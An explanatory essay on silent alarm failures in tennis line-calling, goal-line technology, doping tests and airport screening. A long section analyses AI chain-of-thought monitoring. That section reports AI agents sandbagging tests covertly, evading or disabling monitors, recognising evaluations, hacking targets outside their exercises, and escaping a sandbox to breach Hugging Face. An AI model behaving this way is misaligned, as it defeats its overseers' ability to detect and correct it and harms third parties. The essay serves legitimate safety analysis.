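In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with 12 cameras on each court. According to the All England Club's *Operational updates for The Championships 2025* (2024), the system would make the "out" and "fault" calls. A recorded voice announces these calls but stays silent when a ball is in, so players keep playing until they hear a call. This suits tennis, where most shots land in and a call for each would be a nuisance, but the system is also silent when it is switched off.

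Human line judges also had two silent signals that the recorded voice did not replace. They held their hands out flat to show that a close ball was good, and covered their eyes if something had blocked their view, so the umpire knew to make the call.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was serving to Sonay Kartal of Britain at 4–4 in the first set, one point from winning the game. Kartal hit a backhand well past the baseline, but no call came. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that he told the crowd he was checking whether the system was "up and running". After a phone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and the game, but Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

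The organisers first said the system had been off "on the point in question". Later that day they corrected this. It had been off for a whole game on part of the server's side of the court and had missed three calls there. Nobody had told Helwerth it was off, and he had called the first two himself. Those two balls were a sign that something was wrong, but play went on as usual because he called them correctly, which shows how a good backup can hide a failed alarm.

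The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said that staff switch the system off by hand between matches and that someone did so by accident during this match (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). She said that the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should have told the umpire.

Under the rules, if the system fails to make a call, the umpire must make it, and if he can't tell where the ball landed, the players replay the point. He can apply this rule only if he knows the system has failed. *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point'* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether umpires could overrule a working system. An umpire who saw a ball land long and heard nothing therefore didn't know whether to call it out or trust the system. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her afterwards that he too had seen the ball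 out, while Bolton assumed he had not seen it properly. Pavlyuchenkova also said that when no call came, she sometimes wondered whether she was crazy to think a ball was long.

Until 2024, players at Wimbledon could challenge a call and have it reviewed electronically. The tournament dropped these challenges when it dropped the line judges (Associated Press, 2025), so players lost their formal way of questioning a missing call.

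### Accurate when switched on

After the match, the club said it had "full confidence in the accuracy of the ball-tracking technology". That confidence may well have been justified, but accuracy describes how well the system judges the balls it tracks. During that game, the system was not active on that part of the court, so its sensitivity there was zero. Tim Henman, a former player who defended the system, told the BBC that it works extremely well "when it's activated".

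The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. According to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025), it said that "this error cannot now be repeated". That is a good fix for this mistake, but the system can be inactive for other reasons. Days later, in the quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, a player began to serve while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court. The club explained that the system had therefore not recognised the start of the point, according to theScore's *Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system malfunctions in quarterfinal*. This time everybody noticed, because the system wrongly called "fault" during the rally.

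The All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026) announced that scoreboards on every court would show "out" and "fault" calls. It also announced video review on six courts for umpires' judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Associated Press' *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026) reports that line calls are separate from video review. The scoreboards help players who can't hear the spoken calls. But if a scoreboard shows only "out" and "fault", a blank one can still mean either that the ball was in or that the system is off.

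During Wimbledon qualifying in 2026, the line calling system's audio "out" calls went silent for a while on Monday 22 June. Two days later, according to CNA's *Line calling system glitch halts play at baking hot Wimbledon qualifying*, a power failure stopped the system and officials suspended play on all courts for about an hour. The power failure disrupted play more than the previous year's mistake on Centre Court, but it was safer in one respect, because officials knew the system was down and did not take its silence to mean that balls were in.

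### The goal at Villa Park

Hawk-Eye also supplies the English Premier League's goal-line technology. On 17 June 2020, Aston Villa hosted Sheffield United in the league's first match after its pandemic break. Villa's goalkeeper, Ørjan Nyland, caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own goal line as he stumbled backwards. The referee's watch should have vibrated to signal a goal, but it did nothing. Play continued, and the match ended 0–0.

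The system points seven cameras at each goal. Software looks for the ball in each image, but one image shows only the direction of the ball from that camera. To find the ball's position, the software works out where the lines of sight from at least two cameras meet. If the whole ball has crossed the goal line, the system signals the referee's watch within about a second.

Hawk-Eye apologised and said that the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had largely hidden the ball from all seven cameras, which had never happened before in more than 9,000 matches. The officials had tested the system before kick-off, and Hawk-Eye said it had stayed functional throughout. But a test with a ball in an empty goal cannot reproduce a crowd of players around the goalkeeper. The 9,000 matches are also weaker evidence than they sound, because many matches have no close goal-line decision to test the system.

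The referee's watch had no way to signal that the cameras had lost the ball. Like the stall warning on Air France 447, it stayed silent both when there was nothing to report and when the system had no valid reading. Hawk-Eye could in principle send a separate "ball not located" message, but it might go off in every goalmouth scramble and distract the referee. It would make more sense to send the message to the video assistant referee, who watches replays and can advise the referee.

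The video assistant could have checked the goal that evening. The body that runs refereeing in England said he did not intervene because the officials on the pitch had received no signal and the situation was unique. He thus treated Hawk-Eye's silence as a reason not to check the replays, even though they did not depend on Hawk-Eye. Villa finished the season one point above the relegation places.

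### Why a negative drug test is weak evidence

Goal-line cameras cover a whole match, but drug testers may see an athlete only a few times a year. They can catch a drug user only within the detection window, the period after a dose when a laboratory can still find the substance or its breakdown products. The window can last months for some injected steroids but less than a day for a small dose of erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells.

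Suppose that 20 percent of athletes in a sport use a drug that is detectable for two days after each dose, and they take it every 20 days. (The figures are invented.) A test on a random day has a 10 percent chance of catching a user. If the laboratory makes no mistakes, a negative test lowers the probability that an athlete is a user only from 20 to 18.4 percent:

P(user | negative) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.184

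Ten independent negative tests would lower it to 8 percent. But the tests are not independent if the athlete plans around them. Someone who takes a small dose late in the evening, when testers rarely visit, might pass all ten for the same reason. Anti-doping authorities therefore make many top athletes name an hour each day when testers can find them, and may test them without notice at other times. They also send laboratories blind samples, which check the analysis but not whether the testers arrived in time.

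A laboratory can also miss a drug it isn't looking for. Athletes used the steroid THG undetected until 2003, when a coach sent American officials a syringe containing it and a laboratory developed a test. The International Testing Agency and the International Olympic Committee had stored samples from the 2012 London Olympics reanalysed with newer methods and found more than 70 further doping violations, many of them from steroids whose long-lasting traces earlier methods could not detect.

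### One positive in a hundred

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023 and found a banned substance or method in 0.80 percent, which is below the often quoted figure of 1 to 2 percent. Some of the positive samples came from athletes who had medical permission, so the share of proven violations was even lower.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 competitors at the 2011 world athletics championships in Daegu and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha later that year. Athletes who dope have good reason to lie even in an anonymous survey, so the researchers used a randomised-response method, in which chance decides which question a person answers.

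Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question, whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and didn't know which question each athlete had answered.

About a third of the athletes would get the harmless question, and about half of those would answer "yes". If π is the share who had doped, then:

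share answering "yes" = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π)

The estimated prevalence of doping was 43.6 percent at the world championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. Only 0.5 percent of drug tests at the world championships were positive, and 3.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. The world championships estimate corresponds to about 45.7 percent of athletes answering "yes" in the survey. More than a third of those answers would have been about birthdays, so a "yes" didn't identify anyone as a doper.

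The formula works only if athletes follow the instructions. With a true rate of 20 percent, the survey would still have produced 44 percent if about 22 percent of the athletes had tapped "yes" without reading the question. Random tapping is a less likely explanation, because almost four fifths of the athletes would have had to do it.

In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi and colleagues (2022) reported results from a second method used at the same events. Athletes saw four harmless statements, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, and one about doping. They reported only how many of the five were true. The harmless statements should contribute an average of 2, so an average of 2.21 would mean that 21 percent had doped. The estimate for the world championships was 21 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 33 percent. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 11 percent, and the researchers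 found signs that some athletes hadn't followed the instructions. Ulrich and colleagues defended their higher estimates in 2023, arguing that the counting method was less accurate than theirs.

Blood samples provide a third estimate for the 2011 championships. Faiss and colleagues (2020) compared endurance athletes' blood values with those expected from populations with and without doping, and estimated that 18 percent had used blood doping, which includes EPO and transfusions. Their estimate covers only one kind of doping in some events, so it doesn't settle which survey is right. But together the estimates make it hard to believe that only about 1 percent of elite athletes in those events doped.

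The surveys covered a whole year, whereas a test covers only the detection window, so an athlete who stopped months earlier might have nothing left to find. The gap between the survey and test results therefore does not mean that laboratories miss almost every drug in the samples they receive. As a rough guide, if 20 percent of tested athletes dope and 0.8 percent of samples are correctly positive, a test catches a doper about 4 percent of the time. If 44 percent dope, that falls to about 2 percent.

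### Looking for the effects of doping

The athlete biological passport, which WADA introduced in 2009, tries to get around short detection windows by looking for a drug's effects on the body. EPO may disappear within days, but the red blood cells it produces last for weeks. The passport's blood module tracks haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly made, called reticulocytes. One measure combines the two:

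OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with a haemoglobin level of 150 and 1 percent reticulocytes has a score of 90. When an athlete stops taking EPO, haemoglobin stays high for a while, but the body makes fewer reticulocytes, which are new red blood cells. With a haemoglobin level of 165 and 0.36 percent reticulocytes, the score rises to 129, even if no EPO is left to detect.

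The software starts with the range expected for similar athletes and adjusts it as the athlete's own results come in. If a result falls outside the range that should contain 99 percent of a clean athlete's values, experts who don't know the athlete's name review the profile. They consider explanations other than doping, such as illness, altitude training or dehydration. Other modules check for effects of steroids and growth hormone. Even if a profile is not strong enough to prove doping, testers can use it to decide whom to test and when.

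An athlete can still evade the passport by keeping the effects small. Ashenden and colleagues (2011) gave ten volunteers small EPO injections twice a week for up to 12 weeks. Their total haemoglobin rose by about 10 percent, roughly as much as from two bags of transfused blood, but the passport software flagged none of them during the treatment. The study was small and tested only an early version of the passport, but it shows that the software could miss a useful amount of doping even in blood samples taken during EPO use.

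It is hard to estimate how many dopers the passport has deterred or caught. Extreme blood values became rarer in professional cycling around the time it was introduced, which could mean that riders doped less or took smaller doses. In athletics, Faiss and colleagues estimated that 18 percent of endurance athletes at the 2011 world championships had used blood doping, compared with 15 percent in 2013, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

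## Can AI developers tell when their monitoring has weakened?

AI developers can find out by testing their monitoring on misbehaviour they already know about. The number of warnings in ordinary use is much weaker evidence, because it falls both when an AI model behaves better and when the monitor misses more. Both may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

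### How a monitor reads an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. As it works, it writes out reasoning, called its chain of thought. The monitor, usually a second language model, reads a record of the agent's work and raises a flag if the record matches a description of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes the company's monitor, which rates the severity of each case from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 is for a step in a broader harmful plan, and only false alarms and artificial tests have ever triggered it. The system also gives each problem a priority, paging the security team for the highest and alerting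 people less urgently for the rest.

A monitor may read only the chain of thought, only the agent's actions, or both. OpenAI's working monitor reads both. Actions alone are enough to reveal that an agent deleted a database, but they may not show whether a model failed a test on purpose or by mistake. The chain of thought might show this, but it may be unreliable because the monitored model writes it.

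### Five conditions for reading a model's reasoning

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it can read. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) argue that monitorability depends on five conditions. They propose an indicator for each condition that developers should publish, and they checked whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already publish them.

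| Condition | Indicator | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and to details of the model's architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | Average legibility score, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the reasoning the model actually did | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests | Partial |
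| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | Difference in performance between monitors with and without it | Full |

The third condition needs several tests because a chain of thought can mislead in several ways. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers check for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and seeing whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The text may also help the model compute without describing the computation, so researchers alter the text and see whether the answer gets worse. To look for hidden messages, they reword the text without changing its meaning. If the model does worse, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader could not see.

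Each condition depends on the ones before it, so a good score on a later one means little if an earlier one has failed. "Partial" often means that a developer reported on a single area, used a single method or published only a summary. Even the full disclosures are hard to compare, because each developer uses its own tasks and measures. Davies and Bearman chose the five indicators from 21 candidates, mostly by using scores from an earlier version, whose authors had assigned them themselves. They call the rankings indicative.

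The five indicators don't measure whether the monitor is running on all the activity it should cover, though the paper notes that security testers have found gaps of this kind. A developer could therefore publish excellent figures for all five and still have no monitor on the computer where an agent misbehaves.

### What OpenAI's tests of Astra found

OpenAI first tested Astra under ordinary conditions, without trying to make it evade a monitor. After Astra did a task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done. The researchers then compared the answer with the known truth. In some tests, for example, they could check independently whether Astra had cheated on a programming task.

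The score is essentially the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone, so a monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour and leaves alone 90 percent of innocent cases scores 0.72. A monitor that never raises a flag scores zero, even if, like a dead gas detector, it is right 99.9 percent of the time because there is rarely anything to detect.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor that read everything also generally did worse on Astra. One that saw only actions did better on Astra, but some of that gain was not real progress. In one test, the score rose because Astra hid a leak of confidential figures more clumsily than Sol did, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was less inclined to hide it.

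For the adversarial tests, OpenAI told the models to misbehave and, in some cases, to avoid detection. The table gives the monitors' recall, or sensitivity.

| Test | What monitored it | Recall for Sol | Recall for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperform on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection | Specialised monitor, chain of thought only | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Same | First layer of OpenAI's working monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
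| Underperform on programming tasks and avoid detection | Specialised monitor, chain of thought only | No result | 0% |
| Same | First layer of OpenAI's working monitor | No result | 2.1% |
| Attack a forbidden target, with no mention of a monitor | Chain of thought only | Not given | 100% |
| Attack a forbidden target | Chain of thought and actions | Not given | 100% |

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look harmless in a safety test. Sol has no result for the programming tasks because it did not underperform even when told to. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

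The table shows two different faults. The specialised monitor degraded, since it had worked on Sol but largely failed on Astra. The first layer of the working monitor caught almost none of the underperformance on the multiple-choice test from either model, so that weakness existed before Astra did. Comparing the two models would have shown no decline on that test and given no cause for concern.

The monitors did much better against sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a replica of its own systems, for example by disabling monitoring, a specialised monitor that saw everything caught nearly every successful attempt. However, the working monitor sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team, and a flag that nobody reads during an attack may be no more useful than a missed detection.

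OpenAI also found that Astra may become harder to monitor even when it isn't told to hide anything. In the test with the forbidden target, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought substantially lowered that monitor's recall. A similar notice made little difference in the multiple-choice test.

### Why did monitorability fall?

One likely reason is that Astra needs to write out less of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had both models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without a chain of thought. It found that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But the finding fits OpenAI's explanation of the ordinary tests, which attributes most of the gap to chains of thought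 that were short or empty and often left out the evidence a monitor needed.

Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models exam questions along with an arbitrary rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. In AISI's own test, the figures were 93 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Sol. Davies and Bearman think a model probably needs this kind of control to mislead a monitor on purpose, but a model that has it won't necessarily hide anything.

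OpenAI does not know where the extra control came from. It grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but had not done so in earlier models. A known danger is that penalising suspicious statements in the chain of thought may teach a model to omit them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind.

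Astra's architecture is another possible cause. According to Davies and Bearman, press reports suggested that Astra uses a "looped transformer", a design that can do more reasoning internally before it writes anything, though OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but its statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to do without one. Outsiders can't settle the question unless OpenAI shows them the design, which is why the first of the five indicators includes the design.

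Other developers have reported mixed results. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but found its reasoning legible. It also found that Argon could control its reasoning no more easily than Gemini 3.1 Pro could when the reasoning was the same length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model.

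### Half as many flags

OpenAI also compared how often the two models misbehave in everyday programming. It replayed 54,218 conversations in which its employees had given tasks to Codex, its coding agent, stopping before the last turn. Astra and Sol each produced a new last turn, while another program simulated their tools' responses. The monitor raised 34 flags of severity 3 or higher for Astra (0.063 percent of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135 percent).

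That is 53 percent fewer, but the number of flags depends on both the model and the monitor:

flags = serious actions × sensitivity + false alarms

Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms. If it caught 80 percent of Sol's serious actions, Sol's 73 flags would correspond to about 91 such actions. If it caught only about 37 percent of Astra's, Astra's 34 flags would correspond to roughly the same number. In general, the drop from 73 flags to 34 would reflect no improvement if the monitor's sensitivity had fallen to 47 percent of its former level (34 divided by 73).

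The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck alone, but the true ratio could plausibly lie between about 31 and 70 percent. So even if sensitivity had fallen only to 70 percent of its former level, the counts would still be just compatible with no improvement. If some flags were false alarms, sensitivity would have to fall further to explain the difference. With 20 false flags for each model, 14 and 53 real ones would remain, and sensitivity would have to fall to about 26 percent of its former level.

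OpenAI states that it determined misbehaviour "by judging the model's chain of thought", which had become less informative. But the flagged examples it describes include detailed actions, such as taking a password-like token from a running service and using it to read messages, so the monitor presumably had access to the model's actions too. If so, it is less likely to have missed half of such cases, because many of them are obvious from the commands alone.

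Other results from the same simulation suggest that the monitor had not weakened uniformly. Less serious flags also fell, but only from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks, and flags for searching for passwords and similar credentials became more frequent. A uniformly weaker monitor would have produced fewer flags in every category. But a monitor can weaken for some behaviors and not others, so these results are only modestly reassuring.

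Tests that record what a model does, regardless of what it writes, are better evidence. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data occurred in 18.8 percent of Sol's runs and 3.4 percent of Astra's. When OpenAI provided a forbidden shortcut alongside very hard hacking problems, Sol made a substantial attempt to use it 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did.

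In a less encouraging external test, AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The system card gives no figure for Sol, so this test can't show whether Astra is an improvement. Astra often wrote that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI does not know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

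Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol in ordinary programming, but the flags can't show that it misbehaves half as often. It still sometimes goes well beyond its task, as the hacking exercises show.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later.

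OpenAI had received several warnings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents exchanged notes, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop the test.

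On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand what the message board meant. During the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff likewise knew about a failure they did not explain to the control room.

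The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials at OpenAI. That alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems, but it led investigators to connect OpenAI's own agents to the Hugging Face attack by the following day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the secrets agents could read in OpenAI's systems included credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

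OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, and used them on many training runs and most of its employees' coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Their lack of alerts is therefore not evidence of how sensitive they were.

OpenAI's blog post concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says they "could" have. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises the weaker wording. The criticism seems fair, since the staff who investigated the June alert had already found the message board.

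### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A monitor probably could have done this, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". The agents had also regained internet access by 8 July, three days before the breach, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to detect them.

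But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. During its investigation, it improved a monitor's recall for the types of behaviour in this incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI does not say in its post whether the monitor now in use includes those improvements. If it does, catching the July incident is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. OpenAI would need to run the pre-July monitor on the records of the incident to find out whether it could have caught the agents at the time. Testing how the new monitor handles surprises would require incidents that played no part in its design.

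The post doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. A monitor that paged the security team every hour would also have paged them more than a day before the breach, but they might have learned to ignore it. A timely page only helps if somebody acts on it, and the June alert shows that they might not have. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which makes the claim more plausible for the future than for July.

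On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base for attacks. A page on 10 July could have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come after the agent took over the customer's application.

An internal model about the size of Sol caused most of the damage, and its reasoning was unusually explicit. Astra writes less and has more control over what it writes, so a monitor that would have caught the July agents might miss Astra.

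### Is the monitoring still worth having?

The strongest reason to keep monitoring is that some misbehaviour needs a lot of reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide that much reasoning inside innocent text. In one test, Astra had to solve a mathematics problem secretly while it wrote software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. A long, complicated plan would probably leave traces too.

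This protection shrinks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. By AISI's measure, the problems Astra can solve without a chain of thought take people more than eight times as long as those Sol could solve. If that trend continues, models may no longer need visible reasoning for harmful tasks that require it now.

The fifth condition concerns whether reading the chain of thought still adds anything to watching actions. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions. But with Astra, the monitors that read the chain of thought became less useful and the action-only monitors became more useful. If the difference disappears, Davies and Bearman accept that developers should reconsider how much effort to spend on keeping reasoning readable. It would matter a great deal whether the difference disappeared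 because action monitors had become very good or because the chain of thought had become uninformative.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) relies mainly on alignment, meaning that the model tends to behave as intended, and treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. This priority is reasonable, but the two are not fully separate. Some of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned, including the 34 flags, comes from monitors that read its reasoning. If monitorability declines further, OpenAI will find it harder to show that its models behave as intended.

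### The limits of a developer's own tests

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make its product look worse. Still, a developer chooses which tasks, monitors and measures to use, and most outsiders can't repeat the tests because they can't see the raw chains of thought.

Some limits would remain even with full access. Astra almost never attacked the forbidden target by itself, so OpenAI had to order it to attack to test the monitor. A monitor's recall may be different when a model misbehaves on its own. The answers used to score a monitor can also be wrong. When OpenAI reviewed one of the ordinary tests by hand, most of the monitor's apparent misses turned out to come from flaws in the test, such as disagreement with the grading program about which action had needed the user's permission.

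A model might also distort the measurement. In a test, the monitor's recall fell when OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, but did not rise when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. The second result is somewhat reassuring, because a model would need to look easier to monitor than it is to give its developer false confidence.

Outside testers had little time and incomplete access. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Astra showed so many signs of recognising the tests that Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. AISI could not finish testing how well Astra can be monitored during long tasks with tools, the kind of work in which the July incident happened. In long simulated hacking tasks, AISI was missing up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that it had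 expected to read. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra can do so.

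## How can the reliability of an alarm be measured?

The best way to measure an alarm's reliability is to present it with known events and count how many it misses. If realistic events are too dangerous or expensive to stage, engineers can test the equipment periodically and calculate how likely it is to be not working between tests. Organisations can also estimate how many events an alarm has missed in ordinary use. The weakest evidence comes from watching an alarm's inputs and outputs without learning which cases were real events.

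### The rule of three

A challenge test presents a known event to a working alarm to see whether it signals. If an alarm misses a share p of such events, the chance that it signals n of them in a row is:

P(no miss in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

An alarm that misses 5 percent of events has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 59 tests in a row. A run of 59 successes is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is no higher than 5 percent. It takes 299 successes to support a limit of 1 percent, and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The rule of three approximates the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate as 3/n after n successes and no misses.

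The same rule applies to any mishap that has not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If 60 patients have had an operation without a certain complication, its true rate could still be as high as 5 percent.

An alarm that misses once during testing needs 93 tests, rather than 59, to support the 5 percent limit. Discarding the series and starting again with the same alarm would be wrong. An alarm that misses 5 percent of events has about a 5 percent chance of passing any given series of 60 tests, but about an even chance of passing at least one of 15 such series.

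The upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a conservative estimate in later decisions may give bad results. Suppose an old alarm has missed 50 of 1,000 test events and a new one has missed none of 30. The upper limits are about 6 percent for the old alarm and 10 percent for the new one, so a cautious buyer would keep the old one, even though the results slightly favour the new one. The paper recommends using everything known about the equipment and considering the whole range of plausible miss rates.

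### What the successes apply to

The rule of three applies only to events like those in the test. Suppose 60 burning newspapers all set off a smoke detector, but 30 percent of real fires smoulder and the detector misses half of those. The detector would then miss at least 15 percent of real fires, three times the 5 percent limit that the tests seemed to establish.

The evidence from 60 tests also depends on whether they used one detector or many. Sixty successes in an afternoon with one detector show that it was working that day, but provide little evidence about whether it will work next year. Testing 60 randomly chosen detectors once each, after they have all been in service for a while, does provide evidence about how often detectors stop working, because a dead one would fail its test. But the result is an average, and a particular detector may be less reliable, for example because it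 is full of dust.

Testers also have to decide which parts of the alarm to include. Covert tests at American airports in 2015 covered the whole checkpoint, with testers trying to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration screeners. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that the screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. In one test the metal detector sounded, so a test of the detector alone would have recorded a success, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

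According to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, officials confirmed the figure of 67 to CNN, but it has never appeared in a public report because the results are classified. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office ran the tests, described them to Congress without giving the numbers. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across all eight airports. He blamed technology, procedures and human error.

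Seventy tests can show that an alarm is bad, but not that it is very good. If the tests were a fair sample, the airport screeners' detection rate for items hidden this way was probably between 1 and 12 percent. That range doesn't apply to all weapons, since a traveller who forgets a pistol in a bag makes no effort to hide it.

In 2013, a former head of TSA complained that covert testers were "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures and could hide items better than any real attacker. The objection is fair for some tests, because an alarm that fails against an expert may still stop an amateur. It applies less to the 2015 tests, since Roth said the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. ABC News had described them as expert teams, but Roth was in a better position to know.

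Later rounds of testing do not show a reliable trend. In 2017 inspectors recorded failures in more than half of their tests, and *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark". That may be an improvement on 2015, or the testers may have used easier items. A fair comparison would repeat some tests in each round and add new ones to cover new threats.

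Even a sound test is wasted if the results don't reach the people who run the alarm. Another round of tests led to a report in November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership.

### Tests that people recognise

People who know they are being tested usually take more care, so the test measures their best work. For *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent up to 42 American medical laboratories portions of the same blood samples, some openly labelled as tests and others disguised as specimens from ordinary patients. The laboratories' lead measurements were outside the acceptable range for 4.5 percent of the labelled samples and 17.7 percent of the disguised ones.

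In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories would have passed on the labelled samples but failed on the disguised ones. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences too small to matter to patients, so the laboratories were not necessarily dangerous. But a regulator who saw only the labelled results would have believed errors were about a quarter as common as they were.

The size of the distortion depends on how often people recognise a test. In an invented example, guards catch 95 percent of test items when they suspect a test and 60 percent otherwise. If they recognise half of the tests, the measured sensitivity is:

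0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

More tests of this kind would make the figure more precise, but it would still be wrong. If the guards learn to recognise every test, the measured sensitivity will rise to 95 percent, while the sensitivity to real intruders will stay at 60 percent.

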